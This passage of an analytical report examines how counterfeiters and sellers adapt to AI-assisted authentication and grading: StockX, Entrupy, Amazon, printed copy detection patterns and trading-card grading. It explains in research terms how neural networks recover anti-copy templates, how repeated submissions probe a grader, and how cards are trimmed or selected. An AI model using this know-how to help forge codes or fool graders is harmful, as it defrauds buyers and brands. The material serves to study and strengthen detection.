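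Public guides describe many of these visible features. *AgentVista* (2026), a set of difficult visual tasks for AI systems, includes photographs of a counterfeit pair of Dior B30 sneakers. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, found authentication guides online, looked up reference pictures of the tongue tag and size label, and correctly identified the shoes as fake. The signs included a poor font on the tongue and misaligned reflective stripes. This is only one successful example. Counterfeiters can also use these guides to correct such flaws.

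Phone photographs can still contain enough information to catch current fakes. *Deep neural network-based detection of counterfeit products from smartphone images* (Garcia-Cotte, Mellouli and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on garments from one manufacturer in shops, warehouses, customs checkpoints and outdoors. The system rejected 3.06% of cases as too uncertain and was 99.71% accurate on the rest. Most of the researchers work for Cypheme, which sells anti-counterfeiting technology. The result doesn't cover fakes that someone has redesigned after seeing the system's verdicts.

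The phone system may also measure more of the bag. A fake with convincing leather but a badly printed interior tag might have passed the old check and now fail. Entrupy has some experience with this approach, since it used the magnifying device only for luxury goods, not sneakers. The new check is easier to fool if the extra visible features don't make up for the lost microscopic ones.

The change almost certainly makes it easier for counterfeiters to test their fakes against the grader. They used to need Entrupy's hardware, but new users can now start almost immediately with a phone. According to a user review on the App Store, the minimum subscription is $139 a month, a small expense for a factory that makes high-priced fakes. The factory could submit a prototype, then change the zip and resubmit it to see whether the verdict changes. Entrupy has also dropped its 15-minute revocation period,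 so each verdict is final as soon as it arrives.

These tests would give the counterfeiter limited information, because an "Unidentified" result doesn't show which of the bag's features failed. Entrupy could also look for accounts that keep submitting slightly different versions of the same bag. But someone who can repeat the test often enough can learn a good deal from pass-or-fail results.

### StockX's layered check

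Sellers on StockX, a marketplace for sneakers and other resold goods, send items to a StockX verification centre, where staff physically inspect them before they go to the buyer. AI helps decide how closely staff inspect each item.

In 2024, StockX began using machine-learning models to give every arriving order a risk score, according to the trade publication SGB Media, which drew on StockX's report for that year. The scores are based on the seller's behaviour, details of the order and how often the same product has failed verification. StockX sends high-risk orders to its most experienced authenticators. It says the system led it to suspend thousands of sellers in 2024 and helped stop nearly 15,000 suspected fakes from reaching customers.

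Staff also scan radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that some brands build into their products. An incomplete or incorrect code marks the product as riskier but isn't enough to reject it. StockX has scanned nearly 10 million tags since 2022. In early 2024 it added CT scanning, which combines X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture of a product's interior. It scans nearly all electronics this way, along with high-risk products and some new releases.

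Each layer requires a different adaptation. A counterfeiter can improve a shoe's leather to satisfy a human inspector, but better leather won't fix a bad RFID code or the wrong structure inside the sole. The seller's history is probably easier to change, because a suspended seller can try to open another account. StockX limits what new sellers can do and says it blocked more than 90,000 suspicious attempts to create accounts in 2024. No single seller controls the product's history. This helps StockX against fraud, but an honest seller with a genuine pair of a heavily faked model also gets a higher risk score because other people sent in fakes.

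StockX has published the following counts. They are the company's own, and the last two periods overlap.

| Period | Items rejected | Value of rejected items | Suspected fakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2023 | About 300,000 | Nearly $90 million | 20% of rejections, including sneakers worth nearly $30 million |
| Year to mid-2024 | More than 400,000 | About $85 million | 40,000 pairs of sneakers |
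| Calendar 2024 | More than 370,000 | Nearly $74 million | More than 30,000 pairs of sneakers, worth nearly $10 million |

The values and the share of fakes in the first row come from StockX (2023), and the number of items comes from Fashion Dive. The trade magazine Footwear Plus reported the 40,000 pairs in the second row, and SGB Media reported the figures for 2024, the latest year covered. Sole Retriever's *StockX Has Turned Away More Than $80 Million in Fake Sneakers* reports that suspected fakes made up 19% of rejections in StockX's report on 2023.

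StockX rejected nearly 250,000 pairs of sneakers in 2024 and suspected that about one in eight was fake. Other reasons for rejection include signs of use, damaged boxes, wrong sizes and manufacturing defects. The number of fakes caught may have fallen because fewer arrived or because more got through.

Errors are less well documented. Sole Retriever reports that StockX approved claims under its buyer guarantee on 0.3% of trades in 2023. That figure doesn't separate fakes from other problems, and it leaves out buyers who never noticed anything wrong. Customers have also accused StockX of rejecting genuine goods.

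### Nike's case against StockX

A lawsuit by Nike established more details about some of the fakes that StockX had passed as authentic. Nike sued in February 2022, at first over StockX's use of Nike trademarks in digital tokens linked to shoes. In May it added claims of counterfeiting and false advertising, because StockX had sold fake Nike shoes that it had verified and advertised as "100% Authentic".

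The Fashion Law's *Nike v. StockX* (2025) follows the case to its end. On March 4, 2025, Judge Valerie Caproni held StockX liable for selling 37 pairs of counterfeit Nikes. Nike's investigators had bought four pairs, and a customer named Roy Kim had bought the other 33. The judge left the trademark and false-advertising claims to a jury.

That trial never took place. On August 29, 2025, Nike and StockX told the court that they had settled, and they dismissed all claims with prejudice, so Nike cannot bring them again. Each side paid its own legal costs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nike, StockX Settle NFT, Counterfeiting Lawsuit Ahead of Trial* (2025), the jury would have decided how much StockX owed for the counterfeits. Because the case settled, the court never set that amount or decided whether StockX's advertising was unlawful.

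Kim had planned to resell his shoes and, according to HIGHXTAR's *Nike and StockX settle their dispute amicably*, discovered they were fake by having them checked on other platforms. The case doesn't give an error rate, because thirty-seven pairs are a tiny part of StockX's trade and neither Nike's purchases nor Kim's were a random sample. It also doesn't test the current process, because Nike made its accusation in 2022 and at least some of the shoes had probably passed verification before StockX introduced risk scores and CT scans.

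### Amazon's screening of listings

Amazon assesses most goods earlier, when a seller submits a listing. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) says its systems scan billions of attempted changes to product pages every day. They check text, logos and images for trademark and copyright infringement before listings go live. Language models that can also process images look for suspicious combinations of words, pictures and prices. Amazon uses infringement reports from brands and complaints from customers to train its models further.

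Amazon says it blocked more than 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to find and report them. Out of a million such listings, that would leave fewer than 1,000 for brands to find. The percentage leaves out counterfeit listings that nobody suspected, and it counts honest listings that Amazon blocked by mistake as successes.

This screening's main weakness is that the grader never examines the product. A seller could copy the photographs and description of a genuine bag and then send a fake. The seller's account and supply chain may still reveal the fraud, so Amazon also checks government identity documents, monitors accounts and looks for links to people it has already removed. Some sellers have adapted to these checks too. Amazon describes brokers who pay people for the use of their identities, open accounts in their names and sell those accounts. It says it worked with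 Chinese police to detain 151 such brokers in 2025.

Amazon inspects some goods physically too. It uses cameras in its warehouses to check for damage and expired dates, and brands can add individual security codes to each unit. It also measures products precisely in a laboratory, because some counterfeits now look so much like the original that visual inspection can miss them. Amazon says it seized more than 15 million counterfeit products worldwide in 2025.

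### How counterfeiters have responded

A better fake may be meant to fool an AI grader, a human inspector or just the buyer. Some fakes are not meant to fool the buyer. Nguyen cites a 2019 report by INCOPRO, a brand-protection company, which found that nearly one in three US consumers had knowingly bought fake clothing, jewellery or leather goods online. Evidence that counterfeiters are adapting to a grader has to include a change that would do little to attract buyers.

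Amazon has found one such change, in which some sellers alter or obscure logos and pictures in their listings to avoid detection. A hidden logo makes a fake handbag harder to advertise, so a seller who cared only about demand would show the logo clearly. Sellers may be hiding partly from brand employees who search for fakes, but this is still adaptation to enforcement. The evidence is Amazon's own description, and Amazon doesn't say how common the practice is or how often it works.

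Nguyen reports that some counterfeiters now use leather from the same tanneries and hardware from the same suppliers as luxury brands. At Vestiaire Collective, a resale platform, suspected fakes rose from less than a third of rejected items in 2021 to more than half in 2025. Srinivasan, Entrupy's chief executive, told Fashion Dive that some fakes now deceive even experienced professionals. Boston Consulting Group makes a similar point about shoppers in *How Luxury Brands Can Counter the Rise of Superfakes* (2025).

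Demand and ordinary inspection are enough to explain why counterfeiters use genuine leather, because it feels right to a buyer and looks right to a human authenticator. It would also be a good way to defeat a microscope, since its texture would be right at every scale. Sharma and colleagues were already testing their system on superfakes in 2017. Srinivasan claims that sneaker counterfeiters collect feedback, but this doesn't show that they are adapting to AI, because the feedback could come from customers. Microscopic changes that no person could see or feel would be much stronger evidence.

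StockX's experience with CT scans suggests that counterfeiters put their effort where people look. The company says they often concentrate on the outside of a product and neglect its internal structure, or struggle to match it. That fits the theory, since improving a feature that nobody checks costs money and earns nothing. If counterfeiters are responding to StockX's scans, the insides of fakes should have improved since early 2024, especially in the products that StockX scans, but the company's published counts don't show whether they have.

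Srinivasan writes in *State of the Fake* that counterfeit production now follows closely behind any product in demand, although the report doesn't measure the delay. Amazon finds that fakes of viral products also go viral, and its early-warning system uses signals from social media and other retailers to predict these fakes. Amazon says that in 2025 it blocked infringing listings for one viral product eight days before the brand shared its trademarks or other protected material.

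Demand explains this speed well, because a fashionable product earns the most while people still want it. Copying early could also exploit a gap in a grader's data, depending on how the grader treats unfamiliar goods. Entrupy's system rejects them, so a gap mainly hurts the first owners of the genuine product. But if a listing screener allows every listing it doesn't flag as suspicious, a seller gains by listing a fake before the brand has supplied the material needed to recognize it. Amazon's example shows an attempt to close this gap, but not that the sellers were trying to exploit it.

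The most counterfeited sneakers on StockX have become cheaper. In 2020 the top model was a Jordan 1 with an average resale price of $3,766. By June 2023 it was the black-and-white Nike Dunk Low, which sold for less than $200, and in 2024 two ordinary Adidas models, the Campus 00s and the Samba, topped the list. StockX points to consumers' growing interest in affordable, widely available sneakers. Fashion Dive notes that StockX's best-selling clothing brand and best-selling Crocs shoe also attracted many fakes or rejections. Counterfeiters might also choose such shoes because inspectors pay less attention to them.

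The timing favours StockX's explanation. Cheap shoes were already at the top of the list before StockX began giving every order a risk score in 2024. This is not conclusive, because StockX (2023) says it was already using machine learning to separate high-risk from low-risk goods. The 2024 score also rises when a product has often failed before, so a cheap model would stop being a safe choice for counterfeiters once enough of them had moved to it.

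StockX's totals also suggest that the fake sneakers it rejected became less valuable on average. If fakes of every kind made up 20% of its roughly 300,000 rejections in the year to June 2023, there were about 60,000 of them. The fake sneakers among them were worth nearly $30 million in total, so they averaged roughly $500 or more, compared with about $330 in 2024. This fall may just reflect cheaper goods across the whole marketplace, because the average value of all rejected goods, most of which were not suspected fakes, also fell by about a third, from $300 to $200.

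Among the sneaker brands Entrupy checks, the expensive ones had the highest failure rates in 2025, with 54.1% of Louis Vuitton pairs and 42.5% of Dior pairs unidentified. StockX ranks models by the number of fakes it receives, which favours popular shoes, while Entrupy measures the share of each brand's pairs that fail. Both can be right if counterfeiters make many fake Sambas but even more genuine pairs are in circulation.

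Entrupy comes closest to claiming that counterfeiters avoid scrutiny. Loewe, a Spanish luxury brand, dropped out of its five brands with the highest failure rates, and the company suggests that counterfeiters may have moved to "softer targets". It also mentions greater market awareness and a larger number of authentications. Loewe submissions grew by 45%, which could have lowered the rate even if no counterfeiter had changed brands. For example, if 20 of 100 bags had been fake and submissions rose to 145 with no more fakes among them, the rate would have fallen from 20% to about 14%.

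## Printed anti-copy patterns and the networks that reproduce them

Entrupy and StockX look for details that a product already has, but a brand can also add one that is hard to copy. A copy detection pattern is a small grid of random black and white squares, usually printed as finely as the printer allows. *Can printable unclonable codes be copied?* (Tkachenko, 2023) describes it as an image designed to lose as much information as possible when someone prints or copies it. According to EUIPO, the European Union's intellectual property office, brands can put these patterns on documents, products and packaging, or inside a QR code, and a phone app can check them. *Printing variability of copy detection patterns* (Chaban, Taran et al., 2022) notes that manufacturers already use them on medicines, including COVID-19 vaccines. The check covers only the printed code, so a fake product in a genuine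 box with a valid code would still pass.

Companies that authenticate bags and shoes publish little about their errors, but there is public test data for copy detection patterns. Researchers have used this data both to forge the patterns and to detect the forgeries. Because the researchers made the forgeries themselves, the results show what is possible but not how often counterfeiters forge these patterns in practice.

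### How a phone checks a code

The brand generates a random grid, called the template, then stores it and prints it. To check a code, the app photographs it, lines the photograph up with the template, and decides whether each square is black or white. It accepts the code if the share of squares that differ from the template is below a threshold. Some systems instead calculate the correlation between the template and the greyscale photograph.

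Even a genuine code has many wrong squares. A square may be only about 30 micrometres across, and ink spreads beyond its edges, an effect called dot gain. A white square surrounded by black ones can fill in completely. In genuine codes from one industrial printer, sorting by darkness alone misclassified about 20% of the squares.

A photocopied code has been printed and scanned twice. Suppose each round flips 20% of the squares at random. Some of the second round's flips undo flips from the first, so 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of squares end up wrong.

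Tutt and Voloshynovskiy (2024), in *Provable Performance Guarantees of Copy Detection Patterns*, derive the best threshold for telling two such error rates apart. If a genuine code has a share *p* of wrong squares and a fake has a larger share *q*, the threshold is

ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)] / (ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)] + ln[*q*/*p*]).

With *p* = 20% and *q* = 32%, the formula gives 25.7%. It treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but Tutt and Voloshynovskiy point out that accepting a fake drug does much more harm than throwing away a genuine one, which is a reason to be stricter about what to accept.

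### How a neural network recovers the template

A more capable counterfeiter recovers the template and prints it afresh instead of copying the damaged picture. This takes a neural network trained on templates paired with scans of their prints. The counterfeiter can produce these pairs by making up templates, then printing and scanning them. The network learns how ink spreads from neighbouring squares, so it can often predict which squares in a grey smudge were meant to be black. The counterfeiter then runs it on a scan of a genuine code and prints the result.

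If the network gets 7.5% of the squares wrong, 24.5% of the squares in the printed fake are wrong (0.2 × 0.925 + 0.8 × 0.075). The gap between genuine and fake codes shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4.5, and the best threshold falls to 22.2%.

In *Clonability of Anti-Counterfeiting Printable Graphical Codes*, Taran, Bonev and Voloshynovskiy (2019) tested this attack on 384 codes, each printed on two laser and two inkjet desktop printers. For each printer, they used 100 codes for training, 50 for adjusting the method and 234 for testing. Sorting by darkness alone got 11% to 15% of a code wrong, depending on the printer. The best network got about 0.2% wrong on the laser prints and 0.7% to 0.8% on the inkjet prints.

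They then reprinted the recovered codes on the same printers. For the Samsung laser printer and the HP inkjet, the usual comparisons could not reliably distinguish fakes from originals. About half of the codes recovered from the Samsung prints had no errors. Those recovered from the HP prints had more, but the printer spread so much ink that genuine codes looked almost as flawed. On the Lexmark laser printer, a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine codes also accepted 60% of fakes. Taran and colleagues thought a practical check should accept at least 99% of genuine codes and no more than one fake in a million.

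These codes were unusually easy to copy because each square was several printer pixels wide. Tkachenko calls such test data unrealistic. *Can Copy Detection Patterns be copied?* (Khermaza, Tkachenko and Picard, 2021) reports results on 1,500 codes with one pixel per square. The best 2019 network got 23.3% of squares wrong, about the same as sharpening the scan and sorting by darkness (23.4%). The paper argued that earlier research had not answered the question in its title. It also found that, with the right processing of the scan, a detector can do far better than the share of wrong squares suggests.

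At the same conference in December 2021, Chaban, Taran and colleagues showed in *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns* that a different network could also recover fine codes. They printed 720 random codes, each 228 by 228 squares, on two industrial printers, an HP Indigo 5500 and an HP Indigo 7600. Their network got 6% to 8% of squares wrong, compared with 18% to 20% for sorting by darkness. Codes with fewer black squares were easier to recover. When only 30% of the squares were black, the network got less than 2% wrong, so an even mix of black and white is safer. When they reprinted the recovered codes, none of the four standard similarity measures reliably separated the fakes from the originals.

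### Detectors trained with and without fakes

Researchers call a grader a detector if it only decides whether a code is genuine or fake. A detector can combine several measures of similarity. Chaban and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on the same data. A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of genuine and fake codes, while a one-class detector learns only from genuine codes and rejects anything too unlike them. The table shows how each did using all four measures on codes from the printer it was trained on. The supervised detector's training fakes also came from that printer.

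| Printer | Detector | Genuine codes rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo 5500 | One-class | 10.9% | 26.4% |
| Indigo 5500 | Supervised | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Indigo 7600 | One-class | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Indigo 7600 | Supervised | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The supervised detector has the advantage here because it trained on fakes made by the same attack. The detectors did much worse on codes from a printer they hadn't trained on. Supervised detectors trained on the 7600 accepted 80% to 90% of the fakes from the 5500. Those trained on the 5500 accepted 4% to 23% of the fakes from the 7600, but rejected 28% to 48% of its genuine codes. The one-class detectors accepted at most about 1% of unfamiliar fakes, but they also rejected nearly every genuine code from the other printer because those codes were unfamiliar too.

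In *Mobile authentication of copy detection patterns* (2021), Taran, Tutt and colleagues tested what happens when fakes improve. They printed 300 fairly coarse codes on an industrial printer, copied each one on two office copiers using white and grey paper, and photographed everything with an iPhone XS. One copier made visibly better fakes. A supervised detector trained on the worse copier's fakes caught all of that copier's fakes but accepted more than 99% of the better ones. A detector trained on the better fakes caught nearly all the fakes from both copiers.

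A supervised detector only has to find some difference between the genuine codes and the fakes in its training data. If those fakes are blotchy, a detector that rejects blotchy codes will make no errors in training but will accept every neater fake. The best one-class detector accepted none of the fakes from either copier and rejected only 0.14% of genuine codes.

That result is encouraging, but the fakes were photocopies, not codes recovered by a network. The result also depended on choosing the right measurements, since some other versions of the one-class detector rejected between 4% and 41% of genuine codes. Each test also included only about 600 fakes, too few to show whether a detector meets the one-in-a-million standard. Even a detector that accepts one fake in 600 would have more than a one-in-three chance of catching them all.

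### Variation among genuine prints

The more genuine codes vary, the looser a check has to be. In the worked example, 20% of the squares in a genuine code are wrong, compared with 24.5% in a network-made fake. A code has 51,984 squares, so chance alone would typically move either figure by less than 0.2 percentage points, and a threshold of 22.2% would almost never misclassify a code. The real detectors made many mistakes, partly because printers damage some codes more than others.

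In a 2022 study, Chaban and colleagues measured this variation on the same two Indigo models. They printed codes in May 2021, November 2021 and February 2022. Ten print runs within one session gave similar results, but the scores of genuine codes differed considerably between sessions, especially on the 5500. Parts wear out, operators replace toner, and humidity may affect the paper. A brand that wants to accept genuine codes from all three sessions needs a looser threshold, which also accepts more fakes.

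The type of paper and the code's position on the page also affected the scores. Each page held 144 codes, and on the 5500 the average correlation with the template ranged from 0.57 in the worst position to 0.63 in the best. A fake of a code from the best position could therefore score 0.06 lower than its original and still score as high as an average genuine code from the worst position. Setting the resolution to 813 dots per inch instead of the native 812.8 made no difference on the 5500 but clearly lowered scores on the 7600.

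A brand can reduce these problems by using a separate threshold for each position or by discarding bad prints before they leave the factory. Either way, it needs to keep measuring its own printers, because a change of toner could otherwise cause the check to reject genuine goods.

Some squares are also more useful than others. Tutt and Voloshynovskiy sorted squares by the pattern of their immediate neighbours and found that the most informative ones came out wrong in roughly 0.1% to 2% of genuine prints. Squares inside a solid black or white area almost never come out wrong, but a counterfeiter's network is unlikely to get them wrong either.

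### Photographing each code at the factory

Since 2024, much of the improvement has come from changing what the app compares the photograph with. In *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns*, Chaban, Pulfer and Voloshynovskiy (2024) made new fakes of 144 codes, and these fakes were harder to tell from the originals than the 2021 fakes. They compared each photograph with the template, a network's prediction of how the template would look printed, or an earlier photograph of the same genuine print.

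The table gives some of their results for the Indigo 5500. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine code scores higher than a randomly chosen fake, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Compared with | iPhone XS | iPhone 15 Pro Max, macro lens |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Predicted print | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Photograph of the genuine print | 1.00 | 1.00 |

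The earlier photograph works so well because it records how the ink happened to spread on that one piece of paper. Even if a fake were printed from a perfect template, its ink would spread differently. But the experiment used the same type of camera for both photographs, and a brand can't control which phones its customers use.

*Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* (Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy, 2026) removed that restriction. Its network takes the template and one factory photograph, and predicts how that print should look through the customer's camera. The researchers trained it without any fakes and tested it on small pieces of each code, about 21 squares on a side. Comparison with the template alone scored between 0.50 and 0.69, while their method scored about 0.99 on both an iPhone XS and an iPhone 15 Pro Max. With 9% of the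 code's area, it reached 0.999, the highest value their data could confirm.

The drawback is that someone has to photograph every code. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly localization for copy detection patterns through print estimations*, had already found that comparison with printed originals worked better even on unfamiliar fakes, but Tutt and Voloshynovskiy dismissed the method in 2024 as impractical for mass production. The 2026 paper, which Voloshynovskiy also co-wrote, argues that one photograph per code is enough and that even a cheaper camera helps. Whether photographing every code is worthwhile probably depends on the product, since it adds little to the cost of a vial of vaccine but may add too much to that of a chocolate bar.

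*Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns* (Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identifies the printer, so it doesn't need factory photographs. The method adds random noise to the template, then gives a model the photographed code and a description of each possible printing history, such as "printed on a 5500, then reprinted on a 7600". It chooses the description that lets the model predict the noise most accurately. On the 2021 data, the method rejected 4.2% of genuine codes and accepted 0.5% of fakes. Simple similarity scores rejected more than a quarter of genuine codes and accepted more than a quarter of fakes.

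It also caught every fake in a test with two kinds that weren't in its training data. But those fakes differed from the training fakes only in which of the same two printers had reprinted them. The method assumes a complete list of possible printers, and a counterfeiter using a third printer model would break that assumption.

### When the counterfeiter has the same tools

In 2021, Chaban and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the same knowledge, equipment and algorithms as the defender. Perhaps few counterfeiters own an industrial printer, which could make their fakes easier to catch. But these printers are sold commercially, so a brand can't count on being the only customer.

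If the counterfeiter also recovers or steals the exact template, a fake printed on an equivalent machine has the same expected error rate as an original (*q* = *p*), so no threshold can separate fakes from originals. A check against the template alone works only while the counterfeiter's network makes mistakes or their printer is different. Tutt's 2026 thesis, *Un modèle mathématique d'impression et d'imagerie*, reports that its methods detect even the strongest attacks known today, but a better network could still make fewer mistakes.

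The experiments also did not test fakes adjusted to the detector. The researchers tried to recover each template as accurately as possible, which was not a best response in the terms of strategic classification. A counterfeiter with the same equipment and a copy of the detector could test each printed label and throw away the failures. If each label had an independent 0.5% chance of passing, one in 200 would pass on average, and the other 199 would cost little more than paper and ink.

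A factory photograph makes this much harder, because the fake has to match one accidental spread of ink that even the brand can't reproduce. But accidental detail is not a complete defence. Help Net Security's *Counterfeit defenses built on paper have blind spots* describes how researchers at the University of Maryland and North Carolina State University found ways to disrupt or bypass a related method, which identifies packaging by the microscopic surface of its paper.

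## Condition grading and altered, selected or resubmitted goods

Sellers of genuine goods also have a reason to influence a grader, because buyers pay more for items in better condition. Trading cards are a clear example. Collectors send sports cards and game cards such as Pokémon to a grading company, which gives each card a grade of up to 10 and seals it in a labelled plastic case. The largest of these companies, Professional Sports Authenticator (PSA), graded 19.26 million cards in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to cllct's *Major authenticators graded more than 26 million cards in 2025*.

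### What a card grade measures

Card graders look at centering, corners, edges and surface. Centering is how evenly the borders frame the picture. On a 60/40 card, the wider of two opposite borders takes up 60% of their combined width. TAG scores cards by machine, and its *GRADING RUBRIC* requires 950 points out of 1,000 for a Gem Mint 10 and 900 for a Mint 9. The front can be off-centre by up to about 55/45 for a 10 and 60/40 for a 9. If the two side borders add up to 5 millimetres, the wider one can measure up to about 2.75 millimetres on a 10 and 3 millimetres on a 9.

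Such small differences can change a card's price more than tenfold. PSA has graded a 1989 Ken Griffey Jr. baseball card more often than any other card. cllct's *What's the difference between a PSA 10 and a PSA 9?* reports that one copy recently sold for $2,030 as a 10, while another sold for $175 as a 9. PSA has given a 10 to only 4% of the more than 113,000 copies it has graded.

At PSA, people still decide the grade. At least two graders review each card, as cllct's *Inside PSA’s move to add grader notes* explains. PSA also photographs every card before and after grading. *Fraud, counterfeit trading cards rampant in hobby, PSA report shows* (Bates, 2026) reports that image models use these photographs to help evaluate grades, detect counterfeits and check whether a card is too small.

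PSA's *Grading Standards* allows graders some discretion when a card is close to a limit. A slightly off-centre card might still get the higher grade if its border blends into the background, making the flaw hard to see. Another card might miss a grade despite measuring within the limits if strong contrast makes the flaw obvious.

AGS, a smaller company, says no person decides its grades. Its machines photograph each card from several angles, use lasers to measure dents and warping, and calculate a grade from the results. TAG also scores cards by machine and gives customers a report with pictures of the defects. TAG graded just over 440,000 cards in 2025, so most sellers still face PSA's mixture of people and models.

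### Altering the card

Sellers can alter a card before submitting it for grading by trimming a worn edge, rebuilding a torn corner, recolouring a faded patch, pressing out a crease or cleaning the surface. PSA refuses to give a normal grade to cards that show signs of these changes, but usually still charges the grading fee.

Trimming can improve a card's edges and centering. Suppose the side borders are 3 and 2 millimetres wide, which is 60/40. Cutting about 0.56 millimetres off the wider side brings the centering to 55/45 and leaves a fresh, sharp edge. The card is then too narrow, which a model can measure. But factories don't cut every card to exactly the same size, so a card that started slightly wide could lose its worn edge and still be within the normal range. PSA therefore also looks for bevelled edges and disturbed paper fibres, according to All Vintage Cards' *The 2025 PSA Fraud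 Report*.

Trimming is gaming, because collectors pay for a card that has survived in good condition, and a trimmed card hasn't. Cleaning is harder to classify. PSA's published standards treat the use of any foreign substance, including cleaning spray, as alteration. *Ryan Hoge 2025 Interview Throwback and Highlights*, a collector's summary of an interview with PSA's president, reports that Hoge considers water acceptable. Hoge reportedly said PSA would accept other treatments if it knew they wouldn't cause damage later, and cited stains that reappeared on sports cards years after they were removed. If later damage is the only objection, a cleaning method that caused none would count as improvement.

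PSA has failed to detect some altered cards. Cardlines describes an earlier scandal in which PSA and other major companies graded hundreds of trimmed cards. The first card PSA graded, a 1909–11 Honus Wagner, also turned out to have been trimmed.

### PSA's 2025 fraud report

On May 7, 2026, PSA published its first fraud report, which covers 2025. PSA estimates that it intercepted fraudulent collectibles with a projected market value of more than $200 million that year. This total depends heavily on the grades the fakes would have received if real. Hoge told Bates that the total would probably exceed $1 billion if PSA valued every fake card as a 10.

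The report distinguishes counterfeits from alterations, which are genuine cards that someone has changed. The table shows how much the number PSA detected rose from 2024 to 2025.

| Type of card | Counterfeit | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 45.3% | 108.7% |
| Sports | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Pokémon | 125% | 407.2% |

The 407.2% figure comes from Particle.news' *PSA’s First Fraud Report Finds $200 Million in Fake Trading Cards*, and the 1.6% figure comes from *PSA Fraud Report Identifies 400% Increase in Altered Pokemon Cards*, a discussion on a collectors' forum.

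News outlets disagree about two of the report's other figures. Particle.news applies the 45.3% rise to counterfeit and altered cards together, but Sports Collectors Daily and All Vintage Cards, which describe the report in more detail, apply it only to counterfeits. Star City Games' *Latest PSA Fraud Report Shows Drastic Increase In Counterfeit TCG Submissions* says counterfeit submissions rose by 250%, but the two more detailed accounts say counterfeits' share of all submissions rose by that much.

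The 250% figure doesn't fit the other numbers, even if it means a rise in counterfeits' share of submissions. If counterfeits rose by 45.3% while PSA graded 26% more cards, their share rose by only about 15% (1.453/1.26 = 1.15). For that share to rise by 250%, total submissions would have had to fall by more than half. The 250% figure is either a mistake or a measure of something else, so the 45.3% figure is safer to use.

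The rise in altered Pokémon cards could also be misleading if it started from a tiny number. One collector on the forum pointed out that a 400% increase could mean 10 cards became 50. The three alteration figures allow a rough estimate of the proportions. If nearly all altered cards were either sports or Pokémon cards, Pokémon must have made up about 26% of them in 2024, already a substantial share, and 64% in 2025 to produce the overall rise. The same method applied to counterfeits puts sports cards at 48% of the 2025 total, reasonably close to the 43.1% that PSA reported.

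### Better detection or more alteration?

Some of the rise probably reflects growth in Pokémon submissions. Arizona Sports Fans' *Major authenticators graded more than 26 million cards in 2025* quotes the tracking service GemRate, which found that grading companies handled 95% more game and other non-sports cards in 2025, and 12% fewer sports cards. If PSA's Pokémon submissions also grew by 95%, it detected about 2.6 times as many altered cards per submission as in 2024 (5.07/1.95). The same calculation gives a rise of about 15% for sports cards.

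Better detection could explain all of the remaining increase only if PSA had been missing most altered Pokémon cards in 2024. For example, if it caught 30% of them in 2024 and 78% in 2025, detections per submission would have risen by a factor of 2.6 even if the share of submitted cards that were altered stayed the same. But if PSA caught more than about 38% in 2024, even perfect detection in 2025 couldn't account for the whole rise.

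If PSA's models had improved generally, the sports figure should have risen too, but it hardly moved. PSA might have improved mainly at spotting treatments that are common on shiny modern cards. Still, rising prices gave people more reason to alter Pokémon cards, and collectors on the forum say that dozens of card cleaners submit treated cards. Some of the increase is therefore probably real, but how much is unknown without PSA's catch rate for each year. PSA already includes known counterfeits in its graders' work as blind tests. Doing the same with altered cards every year would help show whether PSA is catching a larger share of them or receiving more of them.

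The report also found that counterfeiters are copying cheaper cards. One frequent target is a 2000 Tom Brady card worth $80 to $120 ungraded and $1,377 as a PSA 10. Matt Hendler, who runs brand protection for PSA's graders, compares this to forging $20 bills rather than $100 bills in the hope that nobody looks closely. He says PSA examines every card rigorously, whatever its value. But Hoge told Bates that cards with a history of fakes trigger extra alerts in the grading software, so a counterfeiter has a reason to choose a card that isn't yet known for fakes. The Brady card is also easier to print than Brady's more expensive cards, which would make it attractive even if PSA treated every card alike.

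Some people submit fakes without knowing it. PSA found that 112 of the 181 copies of the 1952 Mickey Mantle card it received were counterfeit. Hoge thinks many were reprints that their owners believed were real.

### Choosing which cards to send

Sellers can also raise their average grade without altering any cards, by submitting only their best ones. Collectors have long inspected cards before paying for grading, and apps now make this easier. MasterGrade's *Is AI Card Grading Accurate?* promotes a free app that predicts a card's grade under PSA's standards. ZeroPop's *The Grading Consistency Problem* describes a similar model, trained on cards whose professional grades were already known. Both companies have an interest in making their predictions sound accurate.

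Even an imperfect app can turn a seller's loss into a profit. Suppose a seller has 100 cards, of which 20 would get a 10. A 10 adds $200 to a card's price, any lower grade adds nothing, and grading costs $80 per card. If the seller sends every card, the 10s bring in $4,000 but the fees come to $8,000, so the seller loses $4,000. If an app correctly classifies 80% of the cards that would get a 10 and 80% of those that wouldn't, it recommends 16 of the 20 future 10s and 16 of the other 80. Sending those 32 cards costs $2,560 and brings in $3,200, so the seller makes $640.

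In this example, the share of submitted cards that get a 10 rises from 20% to 50%, although no card has changed and the grader is no more lenient. Published grade statistics are therefore a poor guide to the condition of cards that people don't submit. About half of the Pokémon cards PSA graded in 2025 got a 10, according to Sports Illustrated's *Pokémon Powers 2025*, but that doesn't mean half of all Pokémon cards would.

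Selection saves the seller money and reduces the number of hopeless cards sent to the grader. Buyers of ungraded cards are the most likely to lose. In the example, only four of the 68 cards the seller kept back, or about 6%, would get a 10. Sports Illustrated's *PSA 9 vs PSA 10* notes that ungraded cards often sell for more than cards graded 9, because buyers hope they will turn out to be 10s. That hope becomes less reasonable as more sellers check their cards with apps and withdraw the best ones from the ungraded market, which is Akerlof's problem again.

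An app can help with alteration too. ZeroPop's model always gives the same image the same score, so someone could photograph a card before and after polishing it and see whether the predicted grade rose. PSA might still notice the polishing, even if the predicted grade rose.

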